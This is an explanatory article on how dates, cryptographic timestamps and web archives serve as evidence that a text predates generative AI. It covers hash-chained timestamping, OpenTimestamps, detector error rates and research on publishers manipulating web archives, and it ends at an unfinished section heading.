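# Trust anchors built before generative AI and how they erode over time

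## What did people rely on to tell who made something before generative AI?

A trust anchor is something that people accept as a starting point for judging other claims. In the certificate systems that secure web browsing, the term has a narrower meaning, a root key that software trusts by default. For most of the web's history, readers who wanted to know who had made a text or picture relied on a few trust anchors, such as its date, a copy in a web archive, an entry in a public log, or the history of the account behind it. Nobody designed these anchors to separate people from machines, but they had that effect because until the early 2020s few programs could write a page that a reader would mistake for a person's.

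Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or sound on request, ended that. The usual marker for the change is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could use without programming. People who sort material by age treat that day as a cutoff and presume that a human made whatever is older. This presumption has become more useful as AI text has spread on the newer web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022.

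### One old forum post

A post about a leaking dishwasher on a home-repair forum might be dated March 2015 and show "member since 2009" beside the author's name. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that copies web pages, might hold a snapshot of it (a copy labelled with the time of capture) from January 2016. Most readers would assume, without much thought, that a person with a leaking dishwasher wrote it.

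This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the administrator can edit both the 2015 and 2009 dates in the forum's database. The snapshot is better evidence because it comes from an outside party with no stake in the forum, but it only shows that the post existed by January 2016. For the ten months before that, the reader still has to rely on the forum.

Two cryptographic tools could provide stronger evidence. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who recorded the post's hash in 2015 could recompute it today to check whether the text had changed.

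A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the dishwasher post carried a valid signature, a reader would know that somebody holding the key had signed exactly those words.

A hash helps only if the reader gets it from a place where a forger can't change it, since anyone who alters the post can compute a new hash to match. People therefore give hashes to third parties. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. An append-only log is a public record that accepts new entries and that outsiders can check for alterations or removals. Services that handle many files often use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value would change if any of the files changed. A signature has a different weakness, because it identifies a key, and a key can be copied, stolen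 or handed over.

### Four claims that readers run together

The reader of the dishwasher post has probably accepted four separate claims at once:

- **Existence:** the post existed by a given time.
- **Integrity:** nobody has changed it since.
- **Control:** the person who runs the account now is the one who ran it then.
- **Human authorship:** a human wrote it.

The anchors bear directly on existence, integrity and control, though with unequal strength. The snapshot is direct evidence that the page existed by January 2016. A hash from that time, if someone kept it safely, is very strong evidence of integrity, and comparing today's page with the snapshot is a weaker test of it. The evidence for control is the weakest, because the forum checks a password at login but not who typed it, and owners can sell an old account or lose it to a thief. Still, years of posts in one voice on one set of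 subjects are evidence that one person wrote them.

None of this shows that a human wrote the post. A program could have posted through the account in 2015, and a timestamping authority would have stamped its output like anyone else's. Readers infer a human author from the 2015 date because hardly any software at the time could have written the post. Cryptography neither strengthens nor weakens that premise about what software could do.

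The step therefore works only for old material. If the same account posts again in 2026, even an accurate timestamp on the new post doesn't help the reader tell who or what wrote it. The reader has only the account's history, which is evidence of control over the account.

An early date can nearly settle that a person wrote a page, but a late date is only weak evidence that AI did. In Visokay and colleagues' figures for August 2026, roughly three in four pages still contained no AI text, and the share with AI text was only about 6% among US government (.gov) and educational (.edu) sites.

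### Low-background steel

Physicists had a similar problem with metal. Steel made after 1945 often contains traces of cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt that can drown out the faint signals sensitive instruments look for. Cobalt bonds readily with iron in the furnace, so it stays in the steel while other radioactive contaminants leave with the slag and dust. Researchers who needed clean shielding took it from older sources, especially sunken ships. Physicists call this metal low-background steel, and the name is now also used for old data. Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013) mentions that pre-1945 warships had become a valuable source of such steel for research at the US Department of Energy.

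Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, applied the idea to the text on which companies train AI models, and others had drawn the comparison within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The worry is model collapse, in which a model tends to degrade when developers train it repeatedly on its own output. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* explains that developers scrape the web for training data and a growing part of the web comes from earlier models, so each new scrape brings some of that output back in.

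Sandia National Laboratories attribute much of the radioactive contamination in steel to steelmaking and recycling, although the popular account blames atomic bombs. From the 1950s, steelmakers embedded cobalt-60 pellets in the brick linings of blast furnaces to monitor wear, and the pellets fell into the melt as the bricks eroded. Mills then recycled that steel, along with lost medical and industrial radiation sources that had ended up as scrap. By 2013, recycled scrap was the main source of contamination, and fallout was no longer a significant one. AI developers have a similar worry about training models on the output of earlier models.

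Contamination is a worse problem for text than for steel in two ways. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, so a given quantity falls to about a thousandth in 53 years, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most uses. Machine-made text does not decay, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

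The other difference is that anyone can measure radioactivity. A scrapyard can run a load past a detector, and a physicist who doubts the age of a steel plate can test the plate. Detectors for AI text are much less dependable. When Visokay and colleagues ran one open detector on pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. They treat essentially all of those flags as errors. They also report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had marked nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the paper records no conclusive finding. A story printed in 2015 would hardly have raised the question. Readers often have to rely on a text's date alone because, unlike with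 steel, they have no dependable test to use instead.

### Collections that stopped in time

John Graham-Cumming, a software engineer, keeps a public list of pre-AI material named after low-background steel. Palmer's June 2025 column, *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, lists some of its entries: the complete August 2022 dump of Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books, the Library of Congress's photo archives, the code that GitHub put into its Arctic Code Vault in 2020, and the wordfreq dataset. The evidence that these entries predate generative AI varies. For the Wikipedia dump, it is entirely the date of one file, while for a Gutenberg book it is mostly the original printing, often a century or more before the digital copy.

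Wordfreq is a table of how often people use words in many languages, compiled from the open web, social media and other sources up to 2021. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 and gave the reasons in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. The main reason was that AI-generated text had contaminated the data, and Speer doubted that anybody had trustworthy figures on how people have used words since the end of 2021. For example, ChatGPT used "delve" so heavily that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold.

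Pollution was only one reason the updates stopped. X, formerly Twitter, had closed its raw data feed, and Reddit had stopped offering public archives and begun selling them at a price few could pay. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that might be confused with generative AI or might benefit it. Even someone willing to filter out the machine text would have found it hard to continue. The dataset is now useful as a baseline partly because it is no longer updated.

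AI companies rely on the same idea when they buy old books. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that ISBNdb, a book-database firm, pitches printed books from before 2022 to AI laboratories, in orders of a thousand to a million volumes. Printed books are a good anchor because altering a million of them later is hardly practical. But a market for old material gives sellers a motive to fake dates, and most dated things are much easier to fake than a warehouse of books.

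### Where the cutoff falls

The cutoff of 30 November 2022 is approximate, because people were already publishing machine-generated text. OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and its much stronger successor GPT-3 in 2020, and people used both to write for the web. Article spinners and machine translation are older still. Spinners reword an existing text, typically by swapping in synonyms, so that search engines treat it as new. Machine translation makes it less clear what counts as machine-written, since a person composed the original and a program chose the words on the page.

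People who need a cutoff therefore draw it in different places. Speer stopped at the end of 2021, ISBNdb offers books from before 2022, and Visokay and colleagues use crawls from before January 2022 as their human baseline. *Beyond speculation* (2025), a study of disinformation in many languages, instead counts all of 2022 as pre-ChatGPT. Graham-Cumming's Wikipedia dump dates from 2022, the disputed year.

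In January 2022, before generative AI tools were widespread, a detector used in *Machine-Made Media* (2023) classed an average of 0.88% of articles per mainstream news site as machine-generated, compared with 0.39% per misinformation site. The higher mainstream rate may reflect formulaic copy, which a newsroom might automate or a detector might misread. One flagged Reuters article, for example, simply gave the direction of certain markets and funds. The rate on misinformation sites then rose markedly during 2022 and 2023.

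*Machines in the Crowd* (2025) dates the first measurable increase on Reddit to November 2022, though one community, for teenagers, showed modest signs earlier.

In the largest check, Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages, 670 drawn at random from each of 30 crawls between 2019 and the end of 2021. It flagged two as AI-generated. The same company's open detector had flagged 1,593 of the pages but neither of those two, so the researchers interpret its early flags as mistakes. Their statistical model still estimates that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 were AI-generated, depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. Given the Pangram 4 result, most of that estimate is probably detector error that the model's correction did not remove.

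Two in 20,100 is a very low rate, but it is weak evidence about spun articles or older machine translation, because the researchers tested their detectors on labelled machine text that came largely from models of 2023 and later. The figure is also an average over random pages. The rate should be higher among product reviews and pages built to catch search traffic, where spinners were mainly used.

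If an ordinary page has a genuine date before 2022, a person rather than a language model very likely wrote it. A date in 2022 is weaker evidence, and the evidence is weaker still if article spinning and machine translation count as machine authorship.

### Two ways an anchor loses value

An anchor can break when an administrator changes a date in a forum's database, an intruder plants a false page in an archive, a log's operator rewrites an entry that nobody was checking, or mathematicians find a way to forge signatures made with an old scheme. In each case, the evidence for existence, integrity or control fails, and so does any inference about human authorship that readers drew from it.

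An anchor can also stay intact while the conclusion people draw from it becomes wrong. Suppose the owner of the dishwasher account sells it in 2024 to a marketing firm, which sets up a chatbot to post through it. The account still dates from 2009 and its old posts are still there, so it passes every check on dates, but a reader who takes a long history as a sign that a person is posting is now mistaken. The same thing can happen without a sale if the original owner starts pasting in a chatbot's answers.

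A little arithmetic separates the two. Let *p* be the machine-made share of genuinely old items, *f* the chance that an apparently old item carries a false date, and *q* the machine-made share of the falsely dated ones. The chance that a human made an apparently old item is then

(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) + *f*(1 − *q*).

In this example, which uses invented figures, 1% of genuinely old items (*p*) and 90% of falsely dated items (*q*) have no human author. If one date in a thousand is false, the chance that an item with an old date has a human author is about 99%. If one in ten is false, the chance drops to about 90%, even though the genuinely old items haven't changed. Better timestamps, archives and logs can reduce this damage from breakage by lowering the share of false dates (*f*).

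They do not help with the sold account. Its new posts carry true dates, so *f* is zero, and *p* does not apply because the posts are not old. The reader needs to know the share of long-standing accounts whose current posts a person still writes. Before 2022 that share was high enough on most forums that few people thought to ask about it. It can now fall without leaving any trace in the anchor. The forum prints "member since 2009" beside all of the account's posts. Those from 2015 are as reliable as they ever were, provided the new owner has not edited them, but those from 2026 may have been written by any person or AI model.

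## What does an old timestamp prove about a text or an image?

A cryptographic timestamp is evidence that a particular file existed no later than a particular time. Anyone can check it without trusting whoever holds the file. By contrast, whoever runs a forum's database can change the dates in it.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so a later insertion leaves physical traces. A notary or manager also signs the pages now and then. A digital file can be edited without leaving any mark.

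The two researchers, who worked at the telephone research company Bellcore, first considered a service that would keep a dated copy of every document. Clients would have to show it their confidential documents, longer documents would need more storage, and the service might garble or lose a copy. Hashes and signatures solve those problems. The client sends only the hash, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back without storing anything. But an operator can still sign a false date.

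### Chaining the stamps together

Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to make every certificate depend on the ones before it. When the *n*th request arrives, the service signs

C(*n*) = (*n*, time, client number, hash of the document, L(*n*)).

The last item, L(*n*), holds the time, client number and document hash from request *n* − 1, plus a hash of L(*n* − 1). The service also tells each client who made the next request. If a sceptic doubts client 500's stamp, she can ask client 501 for the next certificate, which should contain the hash of client 500's document. She can continue forwards to client 502, or backwards to client 499, as far as she likes.

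To insert a new document into last year's sequence, an operator would have to add its hash to certificates that other clients already hold. The operator can't date a document in the future either, because its certificate must include the requests made just before the claimed time, and those don't exist yet. The operator could still invent a chain of fake clients long enough that a sceptic would give up checking it. The scheme also relies on real clients keeping their certificates.

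A second scheme in the same paper has no central service. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator, which picks *k* other users, and all of them must sign the hash with the current time. To get a false timestamp, a cheat needs a document whose hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users would cooperate, finding one takes about (1/*ε*)^*k* attempts. Even if nine users in ten were corrupt, requiring 530 signers would mean more than a trillion trillion attempts.

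### The newspaper and the tree

Checking a chain is tedious if the nearest trustworthy certificate is thousands of steps away. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed merging many stamps into one event that a lot of people would see. They used a tree of hashes, an idea they credit to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

A toy hash tree with eight files can be worked out by hand. Real systems combine two hashes by running SHA-256 on the pair. This example instead multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The first two file hashes, 12 and 47, give 36 + 329 = 365, so the number above them is 65.

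| Level | Values, left to right |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the eight files | 12, 47, 85, 31, 60, 23, 74, 58 |
| Each pair combined | 65, 72, 41, 28 |
| Each four combined | 99, 19 |
| Root | 30 |

The service publishes only the root, 30. The owner of the sixth file, whose hash is 23, keeps an inclusion proof of three numbers: 60 (on the left), 28 (on the right) and 99 (on the left). A sceptic hashes the file, gets 23, and then works upwards:

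- 60 and 23 give 180 + 161 = 341, so 41.
- 41 and 28 give 123 + 196 = 319, so 19.
- 99 and 19 give 297 + 133 = 430, so 30.

The result matches the published root. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 24, the same steps would have ended at 77. The toy rule is easy to run backwards, so a forger could find other numbers that lead to 30, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

The sceptic never sees the other seven files. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so sixteen files need four hashes and about a million need twenty.

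Haber and Stornetta published the roots of their trees in the *New York Times*. In a June 1994 message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, which May (1994) reposted in *coming soon*, Haber wrote that they had been closing their trees once a week for over two years and printing the roots among the public notices of the Sunday national edition. In the interview *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber also gave 1995 as the date of the small classified ad run by Surety, the company that grew out of the work, and said the ad was still running.

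Libraries around the world keep the *Times*, so a forger would have to alter all those copies. A client who has saved the seal for a file can check it against the printed value without Surety's help, as the company's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* points out, so the check would still work if Surety closed.

### A signature from a trusted clock

The internet standard for timestamps is simpler and requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, describes a timestamping authority that receives a hash, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else. The authority must not examine the hash, beyond checking its length, and must not name the requester in the token.

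This design suits businesses that need to know whether someone signed a contract before or after a thief stole the signing key. If the authority stamped the signature in March and the theft happened in June, the signature is still valid.

The standard does not require the authority to link its tokens or publish them. Whoever controls the authority's key can therefore sign any date, and someone who stole it in 2026 could produce a token for 2015. A reader who relies on such a token is trusting that the authority has been honest and secure ever since the stated date.

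### Stamps in the Bitcoin ledger

OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses Bitcoin's public ledger in place of the newspaper. Computers around the world keep copies of this ledger, which grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, and producing a block takes a great deal of computation. Anyone changing an old block would have to redo that computation for it and every later block while the rest of the network kept adding new ones.

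Each block starts with an 80-byte header that includes a time and the Merkle root of the block's transactions. Todd estimates that the time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

To stamp a file, a user's computer sends its hash to a server that combines all the hashes arriving in the same second into one tree. A second server, which Todd calls a calendar, gets the top of that tree into a Bitcoin transaction, usually within a few hours. The proof is a list of simple steps, such as "add these bytes to the end" and "hash the result", that lead from the file to a block header. One of Todd's sample proofs links a file containing the words "Hello World!" through eleven levels of a block's tree to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

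The calendar servers can't forge a date, because anyone can check the proof against Bitcoin. But they can disappear, and a new stamp depends on its calendar server until the user downloads the rest of the proof.

OriginStamp, an earlier service, hashed each day's submissions as a single list, so checking one stamp required the whole list for that day. Gwern published scripts for it in *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* and now describes it as a former service. A user who never saved the list would have no way to connect a file to the transaction that timestamped it.

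In 2017 Todd used OpenTimestamps on a much larger scale, building one Merkle tree over the hashes of about 750 million files in the Internet Archive and putting its root into a single Bitcoin transaction, as Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* explains. The tree needs 30 levels, because 29 would cover only 536,870,912 files. The proof for any one file is therefore 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus a few bytes to record whether each hash goes on the left or right and a short path from the root to the block header. The full list of hashes would take about 24 gigabytes.

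The magazine's headline overstates how much was stamped. The files were books, films, songs, documents and software. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* notes that the work did not yet cover the page snapshots in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's tool for viewing old web pages, so the January 2016 snapshot of the dishwasher post would not have been in the tree.

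The 2017 date falls two years before GPT-2, so anyone with the file of one of those books and its proof can show that the text predates every language model people have used to write for the web at scale.

### What the stamp leaves open

A timestamp isn't evidence of who wrote a file, since the first person to stamp a text may have copied it from an author who never stamped it. It isn't evidence of truth either. Todd gives the example of Craig Wright, who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and offered a backdated cryptographic key as proof. An old web snapshot helped expose the key. But someone who knew in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming could have made fake keys and drafts then and given them genuine timestamps.

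A fraud carried out over a long period can also accumulate genuine timestamps. Todd discusses ByteCoin, a cryptocurrency that appeared with what looked like two years of history. Its creators could have spent two years timestamping material the public never saw, and every date would have been correct.

A timestamp also does not show that a human made the text or image. *TimeMark* (2026), which proposes embedding the time of generation in AI text itself, points out that a user can stamp a model's output like any other file. Signed records of how someone made a document have a similar limit. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

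An image's timestamp covers the exact bits of one file. A website that shrinks or recompresses a photograph creates a new file with a new hash, so the copy most people see won't match the stamped original. Haber and Stornetta still thought that timestamps would help with photographs, because a photographer who stamps every picture immediately does so before anybody knows which ones will be worth retouching. *Timestamping with OpenTimestamps* (Redaelli, 2025) lists ProofMode, a phone app for verifying photos and videos, among the current uses of OpenTimestamps.

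An early timestamp on an image makes an AI generator unlikely, but someone could have retouched the picture before stamping it. People were already worrying about altered photographs in the press when Haber and Stornetta wrote their paper.

### Latest dates and earliest dates

A timestamp shows only the latest date a file could have been created. A file stamped in 2017 may date from 2016 or 1996, so Haber and Stornetta wrote that people should treat a stamp only as evidence that nobody has back-dated the document.

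To show that a file is no older than some date, its maker has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper for the same reason. A recent Bitcoin block hash works well because nobody can predict it. If an author pastes in the hash of a block from noon and timestamps the file at 3 p.m., that version of the file was created between those times, give or take the few hours of error in Bitcoin's clock.

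The lower limit applies to the file as a whole, not to everything in it, because the author could have pasted last year's essay under today's block hash. Haber and Stornetta point out that the limit is firmer when the stamp is part of the event itself, as it would be if a telephone exchange needed a value from each call before it could connect the next.

Knowing the earliest date a text could have been written doesn't help much in showing that a human wrote it. Even a narrow window between the earliest and latest possible dates can't exclude a language model, which can write an essay in seconds. *Who Wrote This?* recommends that writers keep evidence while they work, such as drafts, notes and records of supervised writing, though it acknowledges that people can manipulate some of it. Timestamps on successive drafts would show that they appeared at a human pace, but a patient cheat could have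 a model write a series of drafts and stamp one each evening.

### Stamping every possible answer

Suppose a forecaster publishes ten correct yes-or-no predictions about a year, with a genuine timestamp from the previous December. If each question was a coin toss, the chance of getting all ten right by luck is 1 in 1,024.

The forecaster may have timestamped every possible set of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and a short program can write them all in an instant. They fit into one ten-level Merkle tree, with a 320-byte proof for each. A year later the forecaster reveals the version that came true and deletes the rest. The proof contains hashes from the other branches, so a suspicious reader who changed one answer and hashed the result might find a match. A careful forecaster therefore adds a long random string to each version before hashing it, so that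 nobody can tell the other versions existed.

Todd describes a two-version form of the trick, in which someone stamps two conflicting logs of the same online chat and later shows whichever is more useful. Someone could also stamp every combination of answers to thirty yes-or-no questions. There are about 1.07 billion, not many more than the number of Archive files that Todd put under one root. A hundred questions would have far too many combinations to stamp.

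The defence is to limit how many commitments a person can make. A forecaster who publishes the predictions openly in December can't disown the wrong ones later. The same is true of a forecaster who announces in advance a single series of stamps, numbered like the pages of a laboratory notebook, and agrees to open every entry.

Flooding does much less to weaken dates as evidence of human authorship. The date is correct, because the stamped version did exist in December, but it doesn't show that the forecaster had foresight. Nobody could have used flooding before 2022 to give an earlier date to a page written in 2026, because they would have had to guess its wording in advance. Flooding works only for short claims with few possible forms.

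### Why archived web pages give changing hashes

Wayback Machine snapshots are obvious candidates for timestamping, but hashing the same snapshot on two different days often gives different results. In *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) found several causes, most of them unrelated to tampering.

A web archive changes a stored page when sending it back. It adds a banner, rewrites links so that images load from the archive, and may insert a comment giving the time of retrieval. Some banners show the number of stored copies, which changes as the archive makes more. Scripts in the old page also run again. When researchers reloaded an archived CNN page from May 2013, the weather icon changed from a thunderstorm to a cloud because the script had looked up the current time.

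An archive can also collect the parts of a page at different times. The researchers downloaded a BBC snapshot from 7 August 2017 on 14 August and again a week later. The archive had no copy of one of the images at the first download but had one by the second. The hash of the complete page therefore changed, even though nobody had tampered with the page.

A cache, which keeps a recent copy to speed up delivery, can hide such changes. Three requests for a CNN page in a little over four minutes returned content with identical hashes because the second and third responses were copies of the first. A request about fifty minutes later returned content with a different hash.

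Hashing only the page's main text file avoids some of this noise but misses tampering with the page's other files. The researchers demonstrated this by altering a NASA page on carbon dioxide in an archive they had set up themselves. Changing a figure in the text from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million changed the main file's hash, but altering a graph did not, because the graph was a separate image file. Hashing every image and script as well catches the altered graph but brings back the false alarms.

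Their eight requirements for a repeatable hash include covering all of the page's original parts and leaving out the archive's additions, cached copies and anything from the live web. Some archives return the original file without additions if the user adds a short code to the address, although the page may then display badly because its links no longer lead to the archive. The problem persisted in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019), a later study of how to check whether archived pages have changed.

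A mismatch between two hashes of a replayed page is therefore poor evidence that anyone has altered it. It is better to timestamp the stored capture before the archive adds anything to it, and an archive can do this for its whole collection. Readers can also download a page and timestamp their own copy, as Gwern does. That shows what was on the reader's computer at the time, but a sceptic still has to trust that the website sent it.

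### From a date to the chance of machine origin

Johnson wrote in *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping* (2021) that stamping a journal before AI could have generated it "proves it was written by a human". This was a little too strong even in November 2021, because GPT-3 was already out. Bayes' rule shows how much a sound date should raise the probability of human origin.

Let M mean that an item is machine-made and D that it comes from a particular period. Then

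P(M given D) = P(D given M) × P(M) ÷ P(D).

*DeGenTWeb* (2026) reports the share of websites on which a detector classed an overwhelming majority of pages as machine-generated. That share was 2.0% in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% in the first half of 2025. A pool of 1,000 sites from each period would contain 20 + 250 = 270 machine-dominated sites out of 2,000, so P(M) is 13.5% for a reader who doesn't know a site's age. Of those 270 sites, 20 are from 2022, so P(D given M) is 7.4%, and P(D) is one half. The formula gives 0.074 × 0.135 ÷ 0.5, or 2.0%.

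That is the machine-made share in the 2022 group. If nine-tenths of the pool came from 2025, the reader's starting estimate would be 22.7%, and a sound 2022 date would still lower it to 2.0%. In the earlier formula for false dates, a sound date sets *f* to zero, leaving only *p*, the machine-made share of genuinely old items.

The 2.0% is probably too high for material from before the cutoff, because that half-year includes December 2022 and detectors make mistakes. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites that the Internet Archive had captured since 2022. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that they found about 35% of newly published sites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, compared with essentially none before ChatGPT.

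A sound date can easily outweigh a detector's flag. Visokay and colleagues measured a 4.5% false-alarm rate for the open detector on English-only pages. If the detector also catches every page with AI text, which is a generous assumption, a flagged page has about an 88% chance of containing such text at the August 2026 share of 24%. For a page with a sound date before 2022, the same flag leaves the chance at about 0.2%, using the commercial detector's rate of two in 20,100 as the share of those pages with AI text.

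The calculation assumes that people were as likely to stamp human work as machine work, which may be false. If 2% of items from the period were machine-made and those were ten times as likely to be stamped, about 17% of stamped items would be machine-made. This matters little for Todd's tree, which took in Archive files in bulk, and more for a single file whose owner chose to stamp it and now has a reason to show it.

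### A supply that cannot grow

Nobody can now make a genuine timestamp from before 30 November 2022. A forger who obtained a signing authority's key could make a false one. If the timestamp instead depends on a root published in an old newspaper or Bitcoin block, the forger would have to break the hash function or rewrite the public record. The set of files with strong pre-cutoff timestamps is therefore fixed.

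The stock of usable old timestamps can shrink, because a proof is useless without the exact file and people lose both files and proofs. Hash functions also weaken with age. Since 2017, researchers have been able to construct pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash, so old timestamps on SHA-1 hashes now prove less, unless someone renewed them in time with a stronger function.

Late stamping is still possible. An anonymous post, *timestamping through the Singularity*, describes an attempt. The poster downloaded the index files for shadow libraries holding roughly 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books, hashed those index files and submitted the hashes to OpenTimestamps. File names in the collection date this to October 2023 or later.

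The stamps prove only that the collection existed when it was stamped, nearly a year or more after ChatGPT's public release. Most of the articles and books are certainly older, but a reader needs other evidence to date a book before the cutoff, such as a printed copy or a library's catalogue entry. The stamps will still help if someone later adds forged "old" books to the collection, since the forgeries won't match the stamped index files.

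## Can web archives show what the web said before 2022?

Web archives can mostly show what the web said before 2022. If an archive copied a page in 2016, its snapshot is good evidence of what the page said that day. It is weaker evidence than a cryptographic timestamp, because the reader has to trust the archive about the date. The page's publisher or the archive's operator can also change what a snapshot shows, and sometimes so can a stranger who buys an old domain that the page depended on.

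### How an archive copies a page and shows it again

A crawler, the program that collects pages, works through a queue of addresses. It downloads each page, stores the response and adds any new links to the queue. Most archives store the results in WARC files, which keep each downloaded item with its technical headers.

The median desktop page takes 76 requests to build, for images, style sheets, scripts and other files. When a reader opens a snapshot, the rewritten links fetch the archive's own copies of these files. If the archive has no copy of a file from when the snapshot was taken, the replay software uses the copy nearest in time. Aturban, Klein and colleagues, in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, note that the gap can be many years.

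The snapshot's date therefore applies to the main file. Most old articles and forum posts have their text in that file, so this is the date a reader needs. The date is less reliable for images and for pages whose scripts fetch the text separately.

Because the archive normally has no stake in the page, many people treat the capture date as proof. Patent lawyers use snapshots to establish when someone first described an invention in public, and others use them to catch newspapers changing articles without notice. According to *We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia* (2026), a conference talk on attacks against archives, Supreme Court judges use them to preserve online evidence. The archives encourage this trust. "Websites change. Perma links don't" is the slogan of Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library runs for citations.

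Outsiders can rarely check whether an archived page has been altered, because most archives do not let them download the WARC files that store the original captures, and the hashes of replayed pages keep changing. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 snapshots from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. They found that 88.45% of the snapshots had more than one hash, and about one in six of those had a different hash every time.

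In 2018, Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host who had apologised for insensitive posts on her old blog, claimed that someone had fabricated content on the blog, in the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues note that an independent service able to verify the snapshots would have strengthened the Archive's case.

### Eight archives and two dishonest publishers

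Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether publishers can cheat archives. *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, presented at the computer security conference ACM CCS, examined eight services: the Wayback Machine, archive.today, Perma.cc, Megalodon (aimed at Japanese users), Ghost Archive, Arquivo (Portuguese), FreezePage and Conifer.

The researchers set up ten websites of their own and asked each archive to save at least 195 test pages, each at a random, unguessable address. They gave each address to only one archive, so the first visitor to each page had to be that archive's crawler. The sites recorded the crawler's network address and the technical details of its connection. Most of the experiments ran for 16 days, at about one request an hour. Because Megalodon had defences against bots, the researchers had to submit its pages by hand, over 37 days.

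The crawlers were easy to recognise. The Wayback Machine crawled from 19 IP addresses, all on a network registered to the Internet Archive, and three of the smaller services used one address each. Archive.today was the hardest to identify. It used 47 addresses on 27 networks, and new addresses were still appearing when the researchers stopped. But its crawlers had only three distinct connection fingerprints under the most useful fingerprinting method.

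An "evasive publisher", as the researchers call it, uses this knowledge to give the archive a different page from the one the public sees, or no page at all. If the publisher's server makes the switch, the stored copy contains no trace of it. A publisher can also write a page that changes once an archive hosts it, because archives drop some of the original page's security settings. One test page showed a red team's name to ordinary visitors and a blue team's name in the archive.

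An anachronistic publisher changes what a snapshot shows after the archive has captured it. The page contains a reference to a resource that does not exist yet. The publisher supplies the resource later, perhaps years later, and anyone who then opens the old snapshot sees the new content under the old date. The resource can come from the live web or from a later capture in the same archive. The archive's stored file of the page has not changed, but the browser now builds a different page from it.

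| Archive | Later change using the live web | Later change using the same archive | Archived page can differ from the public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archive.today | No | No | Yes |
| Perma.cc | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Megalodon | In one viewing mode | In one viewing mode | Yes |
| Ghost Archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arquivo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FreezePage | Yes | None found | Yes |
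| Conifer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In early 2025, seven of the eight archives were vulnerable to later alteration, and all eight were vulnerable to at least one group of attacks. Kirchner and colleagues contacted the archives that April, and all but Megalodon replied. Perma.cc had released fixes by the end of the month, while the Internet Archive was still considering the findings in mid-May.

### What worked, and what it cost

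Archive.today resisted later alteration because it runs a page's scripts once, during capture, and then stores the finished page without them. This also means that nothing on the page works any more. A reader can still scroll around the Wayback Machine's snapshot of OpenStreetMap, but archive.today's is a fixed view. A static copy loses almost nothing for someone who wants to know what a forum post said in 2016, but it is of little use to historians of web tracking and security holes, who need the original code.

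Megalodon kept its snapshots in a sandbox, an isolated frame where the browser does not run code. This worked, but the service also offered a second view without the sandbox. The Wayback Machine and Conifer limited where a snapshot could load code from, but not on all of their own pages, and the researchers used the unprotected pages to get around the limits. Perma.cc and FreezePage give snapshots addresses that are hard to predict, so a publisher cannot easily refer in advance to a later capture.

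None of these measures helps if the crawler received a false page. Kirchner and colleagues recommend running crawlers from many networks so that publishers struggle to recognise them. Perma.cc told them that this kind of evasion was "hard to avoid".

### Whose past can a publisher rewrite?

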